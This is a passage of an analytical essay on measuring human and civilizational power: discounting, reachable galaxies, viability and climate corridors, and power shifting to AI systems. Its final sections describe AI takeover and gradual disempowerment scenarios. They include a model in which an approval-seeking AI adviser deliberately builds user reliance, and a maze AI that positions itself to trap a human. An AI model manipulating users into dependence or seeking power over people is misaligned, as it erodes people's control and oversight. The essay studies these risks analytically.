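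The average in L already includes the chance of extinction, and 2^(−ηP) already gives less weight to years in which people are powerful. Economists often defend discounting on the grounds that people may not survive to enjoy later benefits, or that later generations will be richer, but these reasons don't work well here because the measure already accounts for both. Discounting then only expresses a preference for people who live earlier, which fits badly with Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom, under which it does not matter who has which power. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected this kind of preference as ethically indefensible in 1928. Baum and colleagues point out that ethical theories differ on it, since some value all times equally while others discount the future or count only effects on people who already exist.

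Giving all years equal weight is also hard to accept. In an undiscounted sum over a million years, a century in which everyone alive is powerless accounts for 0.01% of the weight. Slight improvements for later people could then justify almost anything done to people now.

If the future has no end, equal weights cause a mathematical problem too. Suppose P never rises above some fixed level. With γ = 1 the sum in T is then infinite for every civilization that lasts forever, so T cannot tell a flourishing one from a miserable one. A cleverer formula would not fully solve this. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score for endless futures can meet two modest conditions, even if the value of each year can only be 0 or 1:

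- Swapping the values of any two years leaves the score unchanged.
- Raising the value of one year, and lowering none, raises the score.

Peter Diamond had proved in 1965 that even a ranking without numbers cannot meet both conditions if it must also respond smoothly to small changes. Rankings that respond less smoothly can meet both, but later work by William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can write down a rule that does so and compares every pair of futures.

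One possible solution is to use the long-run average, which POWER approaches as γ tends to 1. Swapping two years leaves the average unchanged, but so does improving a single year. A million years without power followed by endless prosperity gets the same score as prosperity from the start. Another approach is to compare the running totals of two futures and prefer the one whose total eventually stays ahead. This works for many pairs but gives no answer if the lead keeps switching between them.

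Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite sums by assuming a finite model. The modeller then has to choose an end date, and without discounting, that date can determine the result.

### The galaxies still within reach

Physics limits how much of the universe a civilization could ever affect. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away so fast that a light signal sent today would never reach them. Ord calculates that everything we can still affect lies within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, where light now reaching us has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond this boundary.

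Each year, about three more galaxies pass out of reach, and the reachable region loses one part in 5 billion of its volume. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that a different model would need a new analysis.

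The bound assumes travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, a civilization could reach only a thousandth as much matter. A civilization spread across the whole region would also struggle to act jointly, because places at opposite edges could never exchange signals. According to Ord, the largest region in which every part can still affect every other has half the radius, and so an eighth of the volume.

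Again, how large the yearly loss looks depends on the unit. If a civilization could leave each galaxy either settled or empty, each year's loss of three galaxies would cut the number of possible outcomes by seven-eighths but lower empowerment by 3 bits out of 20 billion.

For decisions in this century, the proportional loss seems the most sensible guide, and it gives little reason to hurry. A hundred years of delay would lose about two parts in 100 million of the reachable galaxies. Ord observes that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of surviving until departure by one part in 5 billion. He had already argued in *The precipice* that the relative loss matters more than the striking number of galaxies lost.

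Beyond this, the count is of little use for present choices. Nearly all policies leave it unchanged. The exceptions affect whether civilization survives or whether its descendants can ever leave Earth, and ordinary discounting would make even those effects negligible. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and with γ at 0.99 a year, an event that far ahead has a weight that begins with a decimal point and almost 11,000 zeros. The bound also does not measure whether people could agree on what to do in the places they could reach.

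### The power to fix the future

Over long horizons, the measures mainly reflect irreversible steps, so the ability to take such a step counts as a great deal of power. Suppose someone invents a lock that can hold the border open or closed forever. The lock raises the empowerment of today's people over the setting in year 500 from about a billionth of a bit to a full bit. If the agent includes all later generations, the lock raises its empowerment only from 0.92 bits to 1, because those generations could have chosen the setting themselves anyway.

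Once someone uses the lock, everyone has 0 bits of empowerment. Inventing the lock still raises measured empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent could do, including using the lock. POWER follows the same pattern. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the civilization's POWER is 0.663 without the lock, 0.667 while it holds the lock, and 0.5 after someone uses it. The last figure is the same even if the user locked the border in the position they wanted, because POWER averages over all the goals they might have had.

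Harris describes a similar sequence for an agent with a single fixed goal. It would first accumulate POWER by moving to states that are useful for many goals, then give it up by moving towards its own goal. His two-agent maze also separates having an ability from using it. The AI valued being two steps away from the position where it could trap the human. Standing in that position would have taken away its own freedom of movement, and Harris says that in this case it preferred to keep its options.

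A score taken at one moment therefore favours acquiring locks, and only a score that covers later years includes the loss from using them. The longer-term score should also include the risk that someone will use them. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses the lock, there is a 63% chance that someone will use it within a century. Expected empowerment over the border in year 100 would then be 0.37 bits, compared with 0.92 bits if nobody had invented the lock.

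Taking an irreversible step can still be right. Eradicating smallpox closed off many possible futures, and hardly anyone wants them back. The question then is how sure people should be before they act. Heitzig and Potham analyse a small version of this question, in which a person orders a machine to do A or B permanently but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The machine can ask the person to confirm before it obeys, and if the confirmation conflicts with the order, the process starts again.

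With γ = 0.99 per step, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the machine obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two. With γ = 0.9999, the best number of confirmations rises to three. Some constitutions have a comparable rule. Sweden's parliament has to approve an amendment twice, with an election in between so voters can replace the people who proposed it.

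## Computing reachable futures for whole societies

People need to know which steps are irreversible to be careful about them, and for a whole society, finding out usually takes a calculation. Nobody appears to have calculated empowerment or POWER for a whole society. The closest work comes from climate and Earth-system research, where modellers treat humanity as a single, fully coordinated manager with a few controls, such as how fast it cuts emissions. They work out which states allow this manager to keep the world within chosen limits. They examine one goal at a time instead of averaging over many, and give each state a yes or a no instead of a number of bits. Figures without a source are again new calculations.

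### Limits that people can keep for ever

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to study whether a system can stay inside a set of acceptable states. Its main concept is the viability kernel, the states from which at least one policy keeps the system in that set forever. The capture basin is the set of states from which some policy reaches a chosen target in finite time.

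Suppose a village needs to catch 2 tonnes of fish a year, and whatever it leaves in the lake grows by half before the next season. Any stock of at least 2 tonnes is enough for this year, but a stock of x tonnes becomes 1.5(x − 2) by the next, which is smaller than x unless x is at least 6. The viability kernel is therefore every stock of 6 tonnes or more. A village that starts with 5 tonnes can eat for four years, while the stock falls to 4.5, 3.75 and 2.63 tonnes, and in the fifth year there is too little left.

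A four-year forecast would show no problem in that village. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) addresses this by defining the planet's carrying capacity as the highest level of activity that people can sustain until a given date and still end inside the viability kernel. Without the second condition, an economy that was slowly filling its waste dumps would count as sustainable over any period shorter than the time it took to fill them.

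Patrick Saint-Pierre's algorithm finds the kernel by covering the acceptable states with a grid and removing every point from which all policies lead out of the set at the next step. It repeats this on the remaining points until no more can be removed. In the village, the first pass removes stocks below 3.33 tonnes, the second those below 4.22 and the third those below 4.81, and the threshold approaches 6 with further passes. To allow for the gaps between grid points, the algorithm also treats nearby points as reachable, so it tends to keep some states that no policy can keep acceptable. It keeps fewer of these as the grid gets finer.

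Chance makes the definition harder to apply. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on machines that learn by trial and error, defines the kernel as the states from which an agent can avoid failure at all times with probability 1. For a civilization with even a tiny unavoidable risk of extinction each year, that kernel is empty. Modellers then have to accept some level of risk and again choose a time horizon.

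### A corridor of emission paths

*The Tolerable Windows Approach* (Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 1999) applies the same idea to the climate. It starts from the warming that people would accept and works backwards to the emission paths that keep warming within that limit. Most climate studies instead start from an emission path and calculate the warming.

They took their limits from a council that advises the German government. Warming could not exceed 2 °C above the pre-industrial level, half a degree more than in the last warm period between ice ages. It also could not exceed 0.2 °C per decade, and had to be slower still over the last degree, because experts judged that economies could not bear the cost of the damage from faster warming. The researchers added a limit on the manager, who could raise or lower emissions by at most 2% a year. Their climate model had only three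 equations, for total emissions, the concentration of carbon dioxide and the temperature.

The 2 °C limit allowed about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon emissions after 1995, but spread over many centuries. On a smooth path, people could emit at most 370 billion tonnes by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100. The range of permitted emissions in each year forms a corridor. Many paths through the corridor still break the limits, because each point in it is only guaranteed to lie on at least one permitted path. For example, the corridor allows 6.1 billion tonnes a year in 2200, not far below the 7.9 billion of 1995, but only if people first cut emissions by 2% a year until 2105 and then let them grow again.

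Petschel-Held and his co-authors' results on delay are easier to use, because the team checked complete paths of one simple shape. If emissions kept growing at the usual rate, people had 15 years before they had to switch abruptly to cuts of 2% a year. If they began changing course immediately, they could take up to 30 years to reach that rate. When the team tightened the warming limit to 0.1 °C per decade, no permitted path remained.

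*Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches*, part of the 2001 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, describes a corridor that uses the same two temperature limits, covers more greenhouse gases and allows emissions cuts of up to 4% a year. If emissions follow the standard forecast until 2010, the corridor becomes much narrower and sustained cuts of 3–4% a year become much more likely. If poorer countries may also wait to cut emissions until their emissions per person match those of richer countries, the richer countries have almost no freedom left in the first half of the century.

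The earlier deadline, fifteen years from 1995, passed in 2010 with emissions still rising. Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, still found paths that stay below 2 °C, partly because they allowed more actions and set looser limits than the earlier analysis. They assumed people could remove up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year from the air, more than the world emitted in 1995, and they set no limit on warming per decade.

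Bossy and colleagues generated about 15,000 paths of temperature and carbon dioxide and ran them through 1,500 versions of a climate model that all fit past observations. Besides the 2 °C limit, they tested limits on ocean acidity, the rate of sea level rise and the loss of Arctic summer ice. Their "safety level" is the share of model versions in which at least one path stays within the limits.

| Conditions on emissions | Safety level, 2 °C limit | Safety level, all four limits |
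|---|---|---|
| Peak in 2025, no carbon removal | 11% | 4% |
| Peak in 2030, net zero before 2050, carbon removal | 90% | 55% |
| Peak in 2030, net zero in 2050 or later, carbon removal | 80% | 35% |

Delaying the peak in emissions also leaves less time to reach net zero. For a safety level of 67% on sea level, emissions that peak in 2025 can reach net zero as late as 2079, but emissions that peak in 2031 have to reach it by 2055. For all four limits together, the latest possible peak is 2026. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would increase the safety level for a peak in 2035 from 1% to 63%, though Bossy and colleagues warn that it raises ethical questions and could have unexpected consequences.

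The safety level is the probability that at least one successful path exists. It can be higher than the chance that a given policy will work, because the successful path can differ between versions of the model. Suppose two versions are equally likely, and path A works only in one and path B only in the other. The safety level is 100%, but either path has a 50% chance of failing. Bossy and colleagues leave out economic and political obstacles so that they can first map what is physically possible.

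### Shelters, glades and lakes

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much effort it takes to stay within the limits. Jobst Heitzig, who later worked on the measure of individual power, and his colleagues developed a finer classification in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel et al., 2016). They compare humanity to people in a boat who can drift with the current or row. The sunny part of the water represents conditions within the limits, and the dark part represents conditions outside them.

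| Region | What the people in the boat can do |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Drift and stay in the sun for ever |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by rowing for ever, or reach a shelter by crossing the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun by rowing for ever, but never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay |
| Abyss | Visit the sun for a limited time before the dark becomes permanent |
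| Trench | Never reach the sun again |

In a region called a lake, people have to choose between staying within the limits now and being safe later. Heitzig and colleagues also divide the possible states according to which ones people can reach from which others. They call the size of the reachable part flexibility, which is close to the reachable set of the earlier sections, and point out that a more pleasant state can offer less flexibility.

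In one example, two technologies produce the same good, such as electricity from fossil fuels and from renewable sources. Each technology gets cheaper with experience, measured by its total output so far, and more expensive as its current output rises. Producers use both up to the point where the next unit costs the same from either. The manager's only control is a subsidy that halves the cost of the clean technology.

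Write r for clean experience divided by dirty experience, and g for the clean technology's cost factor, which is 1 without the subsidy and 0.5 with it. The cost formulas then give

clean output / dirty output = (r^α / g)^(1/σ)

where α, the learning exponent, is 0.5 and σ, which sets how fast costs rise with output, is 0.2. The clean technology gains ground when this ratio is larger than r, and that happens when

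r > g^(1/(α − σ))

Without the subsidy, the threshold ratio of clean to dirty experience is 1, so whichever technology has more experience takes over. The subsidy lowers the threshold to 0.099, so a society with more than about a tenth as much clean experience as dirty can still switch, and it can end the subsidy once clean experience overtakes dirty. Below that ratio, the subsidy only slows the clean technology's decline, and the society is in an abyss or already in a trench.

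Suppose a society starts with r at 0.2. If it introduces the subsidy at once, its dirty experience grows by about 30% before the clean technology overtakes the dirty one. If it waits until r has fallen to 0.12, dirty experience grows by about another 150% before the clean technology overtakes. If it waits until dirty experience is 2.1 times its starting level, r falls below the threshold and the subsidy no longer works. Total output may have been rising during the delay, with no visible sign of a problem.

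Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, used Saint-Pierre's algorithm to classify the present state of the world. Their model has three variables: excess carbon in the air, economic output and experience with renewable energy. The limits are a maximum of 345 billion tonnes of excess carbon and a minimum output of 40 trillion dollars a year, roughly that of 2000. A manager in the model can lower the basic rate of economic growth from 3% to 1.5%, halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

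They classified the world of about 2015 as a "lake", where people had two ways to manage the future. People could restrict growth forever and stay within the limits, or they could promote renewable energy and exceed the carbon limit for a while before reaching a "shelter", where clean energy is so cheap that the world needs no further management. If people delayed the decision too long, they would lose the second option.

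This is probably the closest anyone has come to locating civilization on a map of its reachable futures, but the location depends on small differences between numbers. Without steering or much renewable energy, the model economy settles at 350 billion tonnes of excess carbon, where climate damage cancels growth. That is just above the limit of 345 billion, though both figures are slightly different conversions of the same concentration, 450 parts per million. If the limit were 355 billion, this damaged fossil economy would count as a shelter, and the present world would probably be in a glade, with no dilemma.

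The results are just as sensitive to the estimate of present experience with renewables. The researchers halved it once to allow for knowledge that people had forgotten and again to be cautious. In the unsteered model, experience shrinks from year to year with both halvings but grows with only the first. Kittel and colleagues say that the model is very simple and that they chose it to demonstrate the method.

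### Why the cost grows so fast

These models have three or four variables and one manager because the calculation soon becomes impossible with more. A long horizon is a smaller obstacle. A century of yearly choices between two policies allows about 10³⁰ plans, but instead of listing them, the algorithm checks each action at each grid point and repeats the check.

The number of grid points is a bigger problem. With 100 values for each variable, three variables need a million points and ten need 10²⁰. Even ten variables would describe a civilization only very roughly, with perhaps one each for population, food, energy and carbon, and none for how it is governed.

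Adding people makes the computation even harder. If each of n people has |A| options, there are |A|ⁿ joint actions to check in every state. For 33 people with two options each, that is about 8.6 billion joint actions. If each person can also be in one of two states, such as having a job or not, there are also about 8.6 billion states. A computer that checked a billion combinations of state and joint action every second would need about 2,300 years to check them all once.

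The modellers also need to know how society behaves, and no theory predicts politics as well as physics describes the carbon cycle. The tolerable windows calculation reduces elections, strikes and treaties to a single number, the fastest possible annual cut in emissions. Petschel-Held's group used 2% and called the value illustrative, while the IPCC's corridor used 4%. Starting from the emissions of 1995, steady cuts of 2% a year would release another 395 billion tonnes of carbon in total, and cuts of 4% would release half as much.

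Some work replaces the manager with players who have their own interests. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025) considers a player who exploits another and could push the system into permanent collapse. It proves that an equilibrium exists in which the exploiter stops short of this, provided that a safe action is always available and the future gains at risk outweigh the immediate gain from taking too much. Suppose continuing is worth 1 unit a year and taking too much brings a 10% risk of collapse. The expected loss is 0.9 units with a discount factor of 0.9, and 9.9 units with a discount factor of 0.99. An immediate gain of 2 units would therefore tempt only the player with the lower discount factor. The result does not assume a benevolent manager, but it covers only two players rather than a civilization of eight billion.

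### What approximations buy

If people are interchangeable, a model only has to count how many choose each option. Thirty-three people with two options each then have 34 joint actions instead of 8.6 billion, and eight billion people have about eight billion. However, the model can no longer distinguish a president from a schoolchild, or represent a shift of power from one to the other.

Bossy and colleagues' study used sampling, which avoids listing every path. One successful path proves that the model world can meet the limits, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it can't. If one plan in a million meets the limits, 15,000 random plans have only a 1.5% chance of including it. Such rare plans may be the ones that depend on many people acting together.

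A learning program can search less blindly. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) trained one to find a way into the "Doughnut", the region where people's basic needs are met and the environment stays within its limits. The program succeeded in a small model with two adjustable quantities, but the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, mattered a great deal because the route was long and its first steps brought no reward.

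Linearisation replaces the true dynamics with straight-line responses to small actions. Shah and colleagues used it with iterative water-filling to calculate empowerment for 125 agents. The computation per round grows with the square of the number of agents, rather than exponentially. For eight billion people, a round would still involve 6.4 × 10¹⁹ pairs and take about 2,000 years at a billion pairs a second. If each person noticeably affected only 100 others, it would take less than 15 minutes.

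Small actions around the expected course of events do not reveal thresholds. In the example of the two technologies, a slight subsidy at r = 0.2 makes the clean technology decline a little more slowly. A linear model would predict that a larger subsidy slows the decline further, and would miss the point at which the clean technology stops declining and takes over.

Upper and lower bounds can be more informative than a single estimate of unknown quality. Assuming full coordination gives an upper bound on what a society can do with a given list of actions. Saint-Pierre's algorithm errs by keeping doomed states, so any state it removes is lost in the model, however coarse the grid. A lower bound can come from one working plan or from records of how often people attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, for example, estimate one from interaction logs. If the model is right, the true value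 lies between the bounds, and the distance between them shows how much uncertainty remains.

### How accurate the answer has to be

An absolute score, such as "humanity has 400 bits of power", needs the most accuracy. It also seems the least likely to be accurate, because it changes with the list of goals and the description of states. A modeller who overlooks half of a society's independent choices will report half the bits, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission.

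Comparing two policies requires only the difference between their scores, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. Suppose the policies score 100 and 103 bits, each with a standard error of 20 bits. The ranking has about a 54% chance of being right if the errors are independent, and about an 86% chance if their correlation is 0.99.

Errors are most likely to be shared, and so to cancel, when the policies differ in one respect, such as the year in which the same emission cuts begin. In any model, a forced delay can only remove options, because anyone who is free to act now is also free to wait, but the number it removes depends on the model. Errors are much less likely to cancel when policies work in different ways. For example, slower growth and cheaper renewable energy, the two options in Kittel and colleagues' model, depend on different parameters, some of which the researchers describe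 as very coarse guesses.

Purely qualitative accounts don't support comparisons of this kind. In a 2026 essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, Indy Johar argues that societies should invest in "civilizational optionality", the room for manoeuvre that lets them respond to unknown dangers. He discusses sites from the Himalayas to overheated cities but gives no unit for comparing how much optionality a glacier and a cooler city would each add. He says that because nobody can enumerate the possible futures, losing them is close to an infinite risk. But if every loss is close to infinite, nobody can use the argument to choose which loss to prevent.

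Detecting a large irreversible loss tolerates the most error. If a society had at least 30 bits of power before an event and has at most 10 after it, it has lost at least 20, even if nobody knows either figure exactly. But the loss has to be large compared with the uncertainty, and the uncertainty about thresholds can be enormous. The table shows how much clean experience, as a share of dirty experience, a society needs under different assumptions for the subsidy to work.

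| Learning exponent α | Cost exponent σ | Clean cost with subsidy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 45% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 13.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.1% |

The last row uses the exponents that Kittel and colleagues chose for renewable energy a year after the original example. A society with a share of 20% can switch in every row, while one with a share of 0.01% cannot switch in any. With the same data, a society with a share of 5% is trapped under three sets of assumptions but can easily escape under the fourth. If learning were slower still, with α below σ, neither technology could drive out the other, so there would be no trap.

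Losses that do not depend on such parameters are easier to establish. For example, no plausible change in learning rates would bring back an extinct species or refill an exhausted mine.

Modellers still raise false alarms when they leave out actions that people will later invent, as happened with the corridor without carbon removal, and they overlook real losses when they leave out obstacles, such as governments that refuse to cooperate. Running the calculation twice, once with a generous list of actions and once with only those that existing institutions have already carried out, would show which mistake could change the answer.

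## Human power and total power when AI systems do much of the acting

If machines do more of the acting in a civilization, the civilization may be able to bring about more futures while people control fewer of them. Whether its power has risen or fallen depends on who counts as a member and on what the machines will do.

### Total, conditional and guaranteed power

Suppose machines run a civilization's power stations, ports and hospitals, and eight outcomes are possible. If the machines comply with instructions, people can choose among all eight. If they don't, people can choose between only the two that they can bring about by hand. This example is the author's own, as are all other figures in this section without a source. It has three readings:

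- Total power is what people and machines could bring about together, as a single agent. Here it is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.
- Conditional human power is what people could bring about given a forecast of the machines' behaviour. If the forecast is full compliance, it is also 3 bits.
- Guaranteed human power is what people could bring about whatever the machines do. Here it is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

Total power doesn't depend on who chooses. If the machines ignored people and picked an outcome themselves, total power would still be 3 bits, but both human figures would be 1 bit. Conditional power can also be anywhere between 1 and 3 bits. Suppose the machines comply with probability p, and people who want one of the six other outcomes fail whenever the machines refuse. Heitzig and Potham's individual power, with ζ = 2, is then log₂(2 + 6p²), or 2.78 bits for 90% compliance and 1.81 bits for 50%.

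Turner objects that worst-case definitions leave almost everyone with almost no power. That objection is weaker here because the worst case covers only the machines. Thousands of machines with the same design could fail together, whereas thousands of bakers are unlikely to stop baking on the same day. Guaranteed power still exaggerates the danger when machines are reliable. A city that depends on electric pumps for its water can guarantee very little without them, yet most cities accept that risk. The gap between conditional and guaranteed power is therefore best read as a measure of dependence on machines.

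The next table extends the example to a civilization that delegates in stages.

| Stage | Total power, bits | Conditional human power, bits | Guaranteed human power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything by hand and can reach four outcomes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machines add four outcomes, and people keep their skills | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| People forget half of what they could do by hand | 3 | 3 | 1 |
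| The machines stop responding to people | 3 | 1 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, total power rises by one bit and human power falls by one bit. Of the three measures, only guaranteed power changes when people forget their skills, so only it provides a warning before the machines stop responding.

Measuring each member separately leads to the same problem. Suppose eight people have 1 bit of power each. Eight AI systems with 10 bits each then join them, and each person's power falls to half a bit. With ξ = 1, the average M from the discussion of aggregation rises from 1 bit to 1.5 if the AI systems count as members, and falls to 0.5 if they don't.

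No formula determines whose power should count. Heitzig and Potham include only humans, and expect disputes over who counts as human in very large settings. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* allows animals, aliens and even the dead to count, depending on how broadly an AI system recognises agents. Cannell mentions a formal definition under which an agent is any system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Many AI systems would probably meet this definition, and their owners could increase the number of agents counted by copying the systems.

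In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers a mixed society in which AI systems have most of the control. If the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered people, he writes, this arrangement might be just once the society existed. He adds that this wouldn't mean people should welcome it beforehand, while they can still decide whether to create such systems. A single figure for the civilization's power would hide this choice, so it seems best to publish human power and total power side by side.

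### Power to, power over and lost influence

Bales thinks the common argument that people must lose power if AI systems gain it confuses two meanings of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. When it is illegitimate, he calls it domination, and one party's domination is always another's loss. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and the ability to do more with it, and the patients gain too.

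The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, knowledge and resources help with almost any goal. These are forms of "power to", as are empowerment and POWER, so people don't necessarily lose when AI systems gain them. People could lose if the systems took resources that people need, made the world less habitable, or used their new abilities to control people.

Bales also describes a case in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and build a civilization there. People could still run their own lives, but they would have no say in most of what civilization did. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves somewhat open whether it counts as disempowerment. If people kept 30 independent yes-or-no choices and AI systems gained 970, human power would stay at 30 bits, but its share of the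 total would fall from 100% to 3%. Measuring this kind of loss requires reporting the share as well as the amount.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain great power, but finds the case for radical disempowerment speculative. The most extreme outcomes require systems whose goals have no natural limit and whose abilities far exceed people's.

Human influence could also shrink without any machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer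 spending accounts for about 70% of the economy.

If machines do most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and people have less influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. Firms that gain from automation can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

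People can keep their formal authority in such a process after losing influence. Citizens still vote and workers may still strike, perhaps under an unchanged constitution. But votes were effective partly because governments needed the voters' work and taxes, and a strike puts no pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers. A modeller who lists only citizens' formal powers would miss this loss of influence.

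Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them. In the relative case, people stay wealthy or grow richer, through shares or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards zero. The relative case is harder to measure because richer people can choose among more homes, meals and journeys, so individual power over private goals might rise every year. Only goals that concern the direction of society would show a loss, and a modeller who left them out would report that people were steadily gaining power.

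This argument about incentives could be wrong. The stable labour share suggests that earlier waves of machinery did not push people out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may replace human thinking in every kind of task. That seems a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it doesn't show how quickly human influence would fade or whether governments would respond in time.

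People can hand over tasks without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate may still have effective decision rights, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It uses the term permanent disempowerment only for cases where humanity has lost both its influence and every realistic way to restore it, even if people survive and prosper. This is the difference between the second and last rows in the table of stages.

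### What a person can still guarantee

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a formal model of guaranteed power for the simplest case, one person and one adviser, where the adviser is an AI system that can only talk. People may come to depend on such a system, even though it seems safe because they are free to ignore it. For example, someone who asks for driving directions every day and finds them reliable may stop checking them, and after a year be unable to find the way alone.

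In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε and otherwise carries out their own plan. Reliance then changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The person's power is

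W(x, ε) = max min V

where V is the discounted value, by some goal, that the person can expect from state x. The maximum is over the person's plans, and the minimum is over everything the adviser might say. W is therefore the value that the person can secure even if the adviser works against them. The formula holds ε fixed, and the person's own plan may not depend on the messages.

Oberman proves that W never rises as ε grows, as long as the adviser could also recommend anything the person might have done alone. The proof covers every possible goal, so we can know the direction of the change without listing goals. This is an advantage over the measures that depend on such a list, although the size of the loss still depends on the goal.

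A person with a good adviser may be better off than before even though W has fallen. Oberman uses the term "benevolence credit" for the difference between what the person can expect from the actual adviser and what they can guarantee. The 2-bit difference between conditional and guaranteed power in the eight-outcome example corresponds to this credit.

The model also shows why an adviser might build reliance on purpose. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in every round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, the person always does the hard task. A hostile adviser would recommend the easy one, so the guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε.

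The adviser's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units because it is slightly less useful. Starting from ε = 0, it also adds 0.01 to ε, and people who rely on the adviser rate every later answer that much higher. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains from the first such message total 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The adviser's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in a 15-round session, but to do so in a 16-round session.

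With no limit on the length of the relationship and no fading, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would continue until the person followed its advice about 90% of the time. The adviser has the same abilities and reward weights in all these cases, so a safety test that examined single answers or short sessions would miss the problem.

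Oberman compares three safeguards. Checking the level of reliance once, at launch, achieves nothing because the conversation changes that level afterwards. A fixed cap on reliance limits the person's loss of the guarantee to at most ε/(1 − γ)², but this limit is loose. With γ = 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither the cap nor the wipe undoes what the adviser has already led the person to do.

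The results concern a single relationship between a user and an adviser. Oberman notes that the people who would impose a cap on a whole society are users themselves, so their judgement may depend on the same advice. The model also leaves out skills that fade through disuse, changes in what the person wants, and people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. In a civilization, a few systems may advise almost everyone. We could then infer little from individual guarantees about what people could do together if all their advisers failed at once.

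### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a second rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

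The ratings covered three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would hand moral judgements to the assistant, and that the user would hand over actions that ought to express their own values. In a typical case of the third, users asked the assistant for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
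|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that such distortion had occurred | 0.048% |
| Signs that users had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. The figures for harm that actually occurred are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The ratings are also somewhat rough. More than 95% were within one step of a human's rating, but one step is a considerable difference on a four-step scale.

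In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that an adviser can gain approval by building reliance, although it doesn't show that reliance caused the approval. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

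These percentages do not measure a society's power, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim they do. They could examine only single conversations, and their definition concerns what happens to a user, not what the user is able to do. In their example, someone forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting a satellite receiver. This is not a loss under their definition, but it is a loss of guaranteed power, because the satellites could fail. They also distinguish their subject from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Everyone in a country could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in every conversation, and still have no influence over an economy that could run without them.

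### Aggregate human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of aggregate power as an objective for AI systems. They derive how a system pursuing that objective would behave in several toy models, most with one person and one machine.

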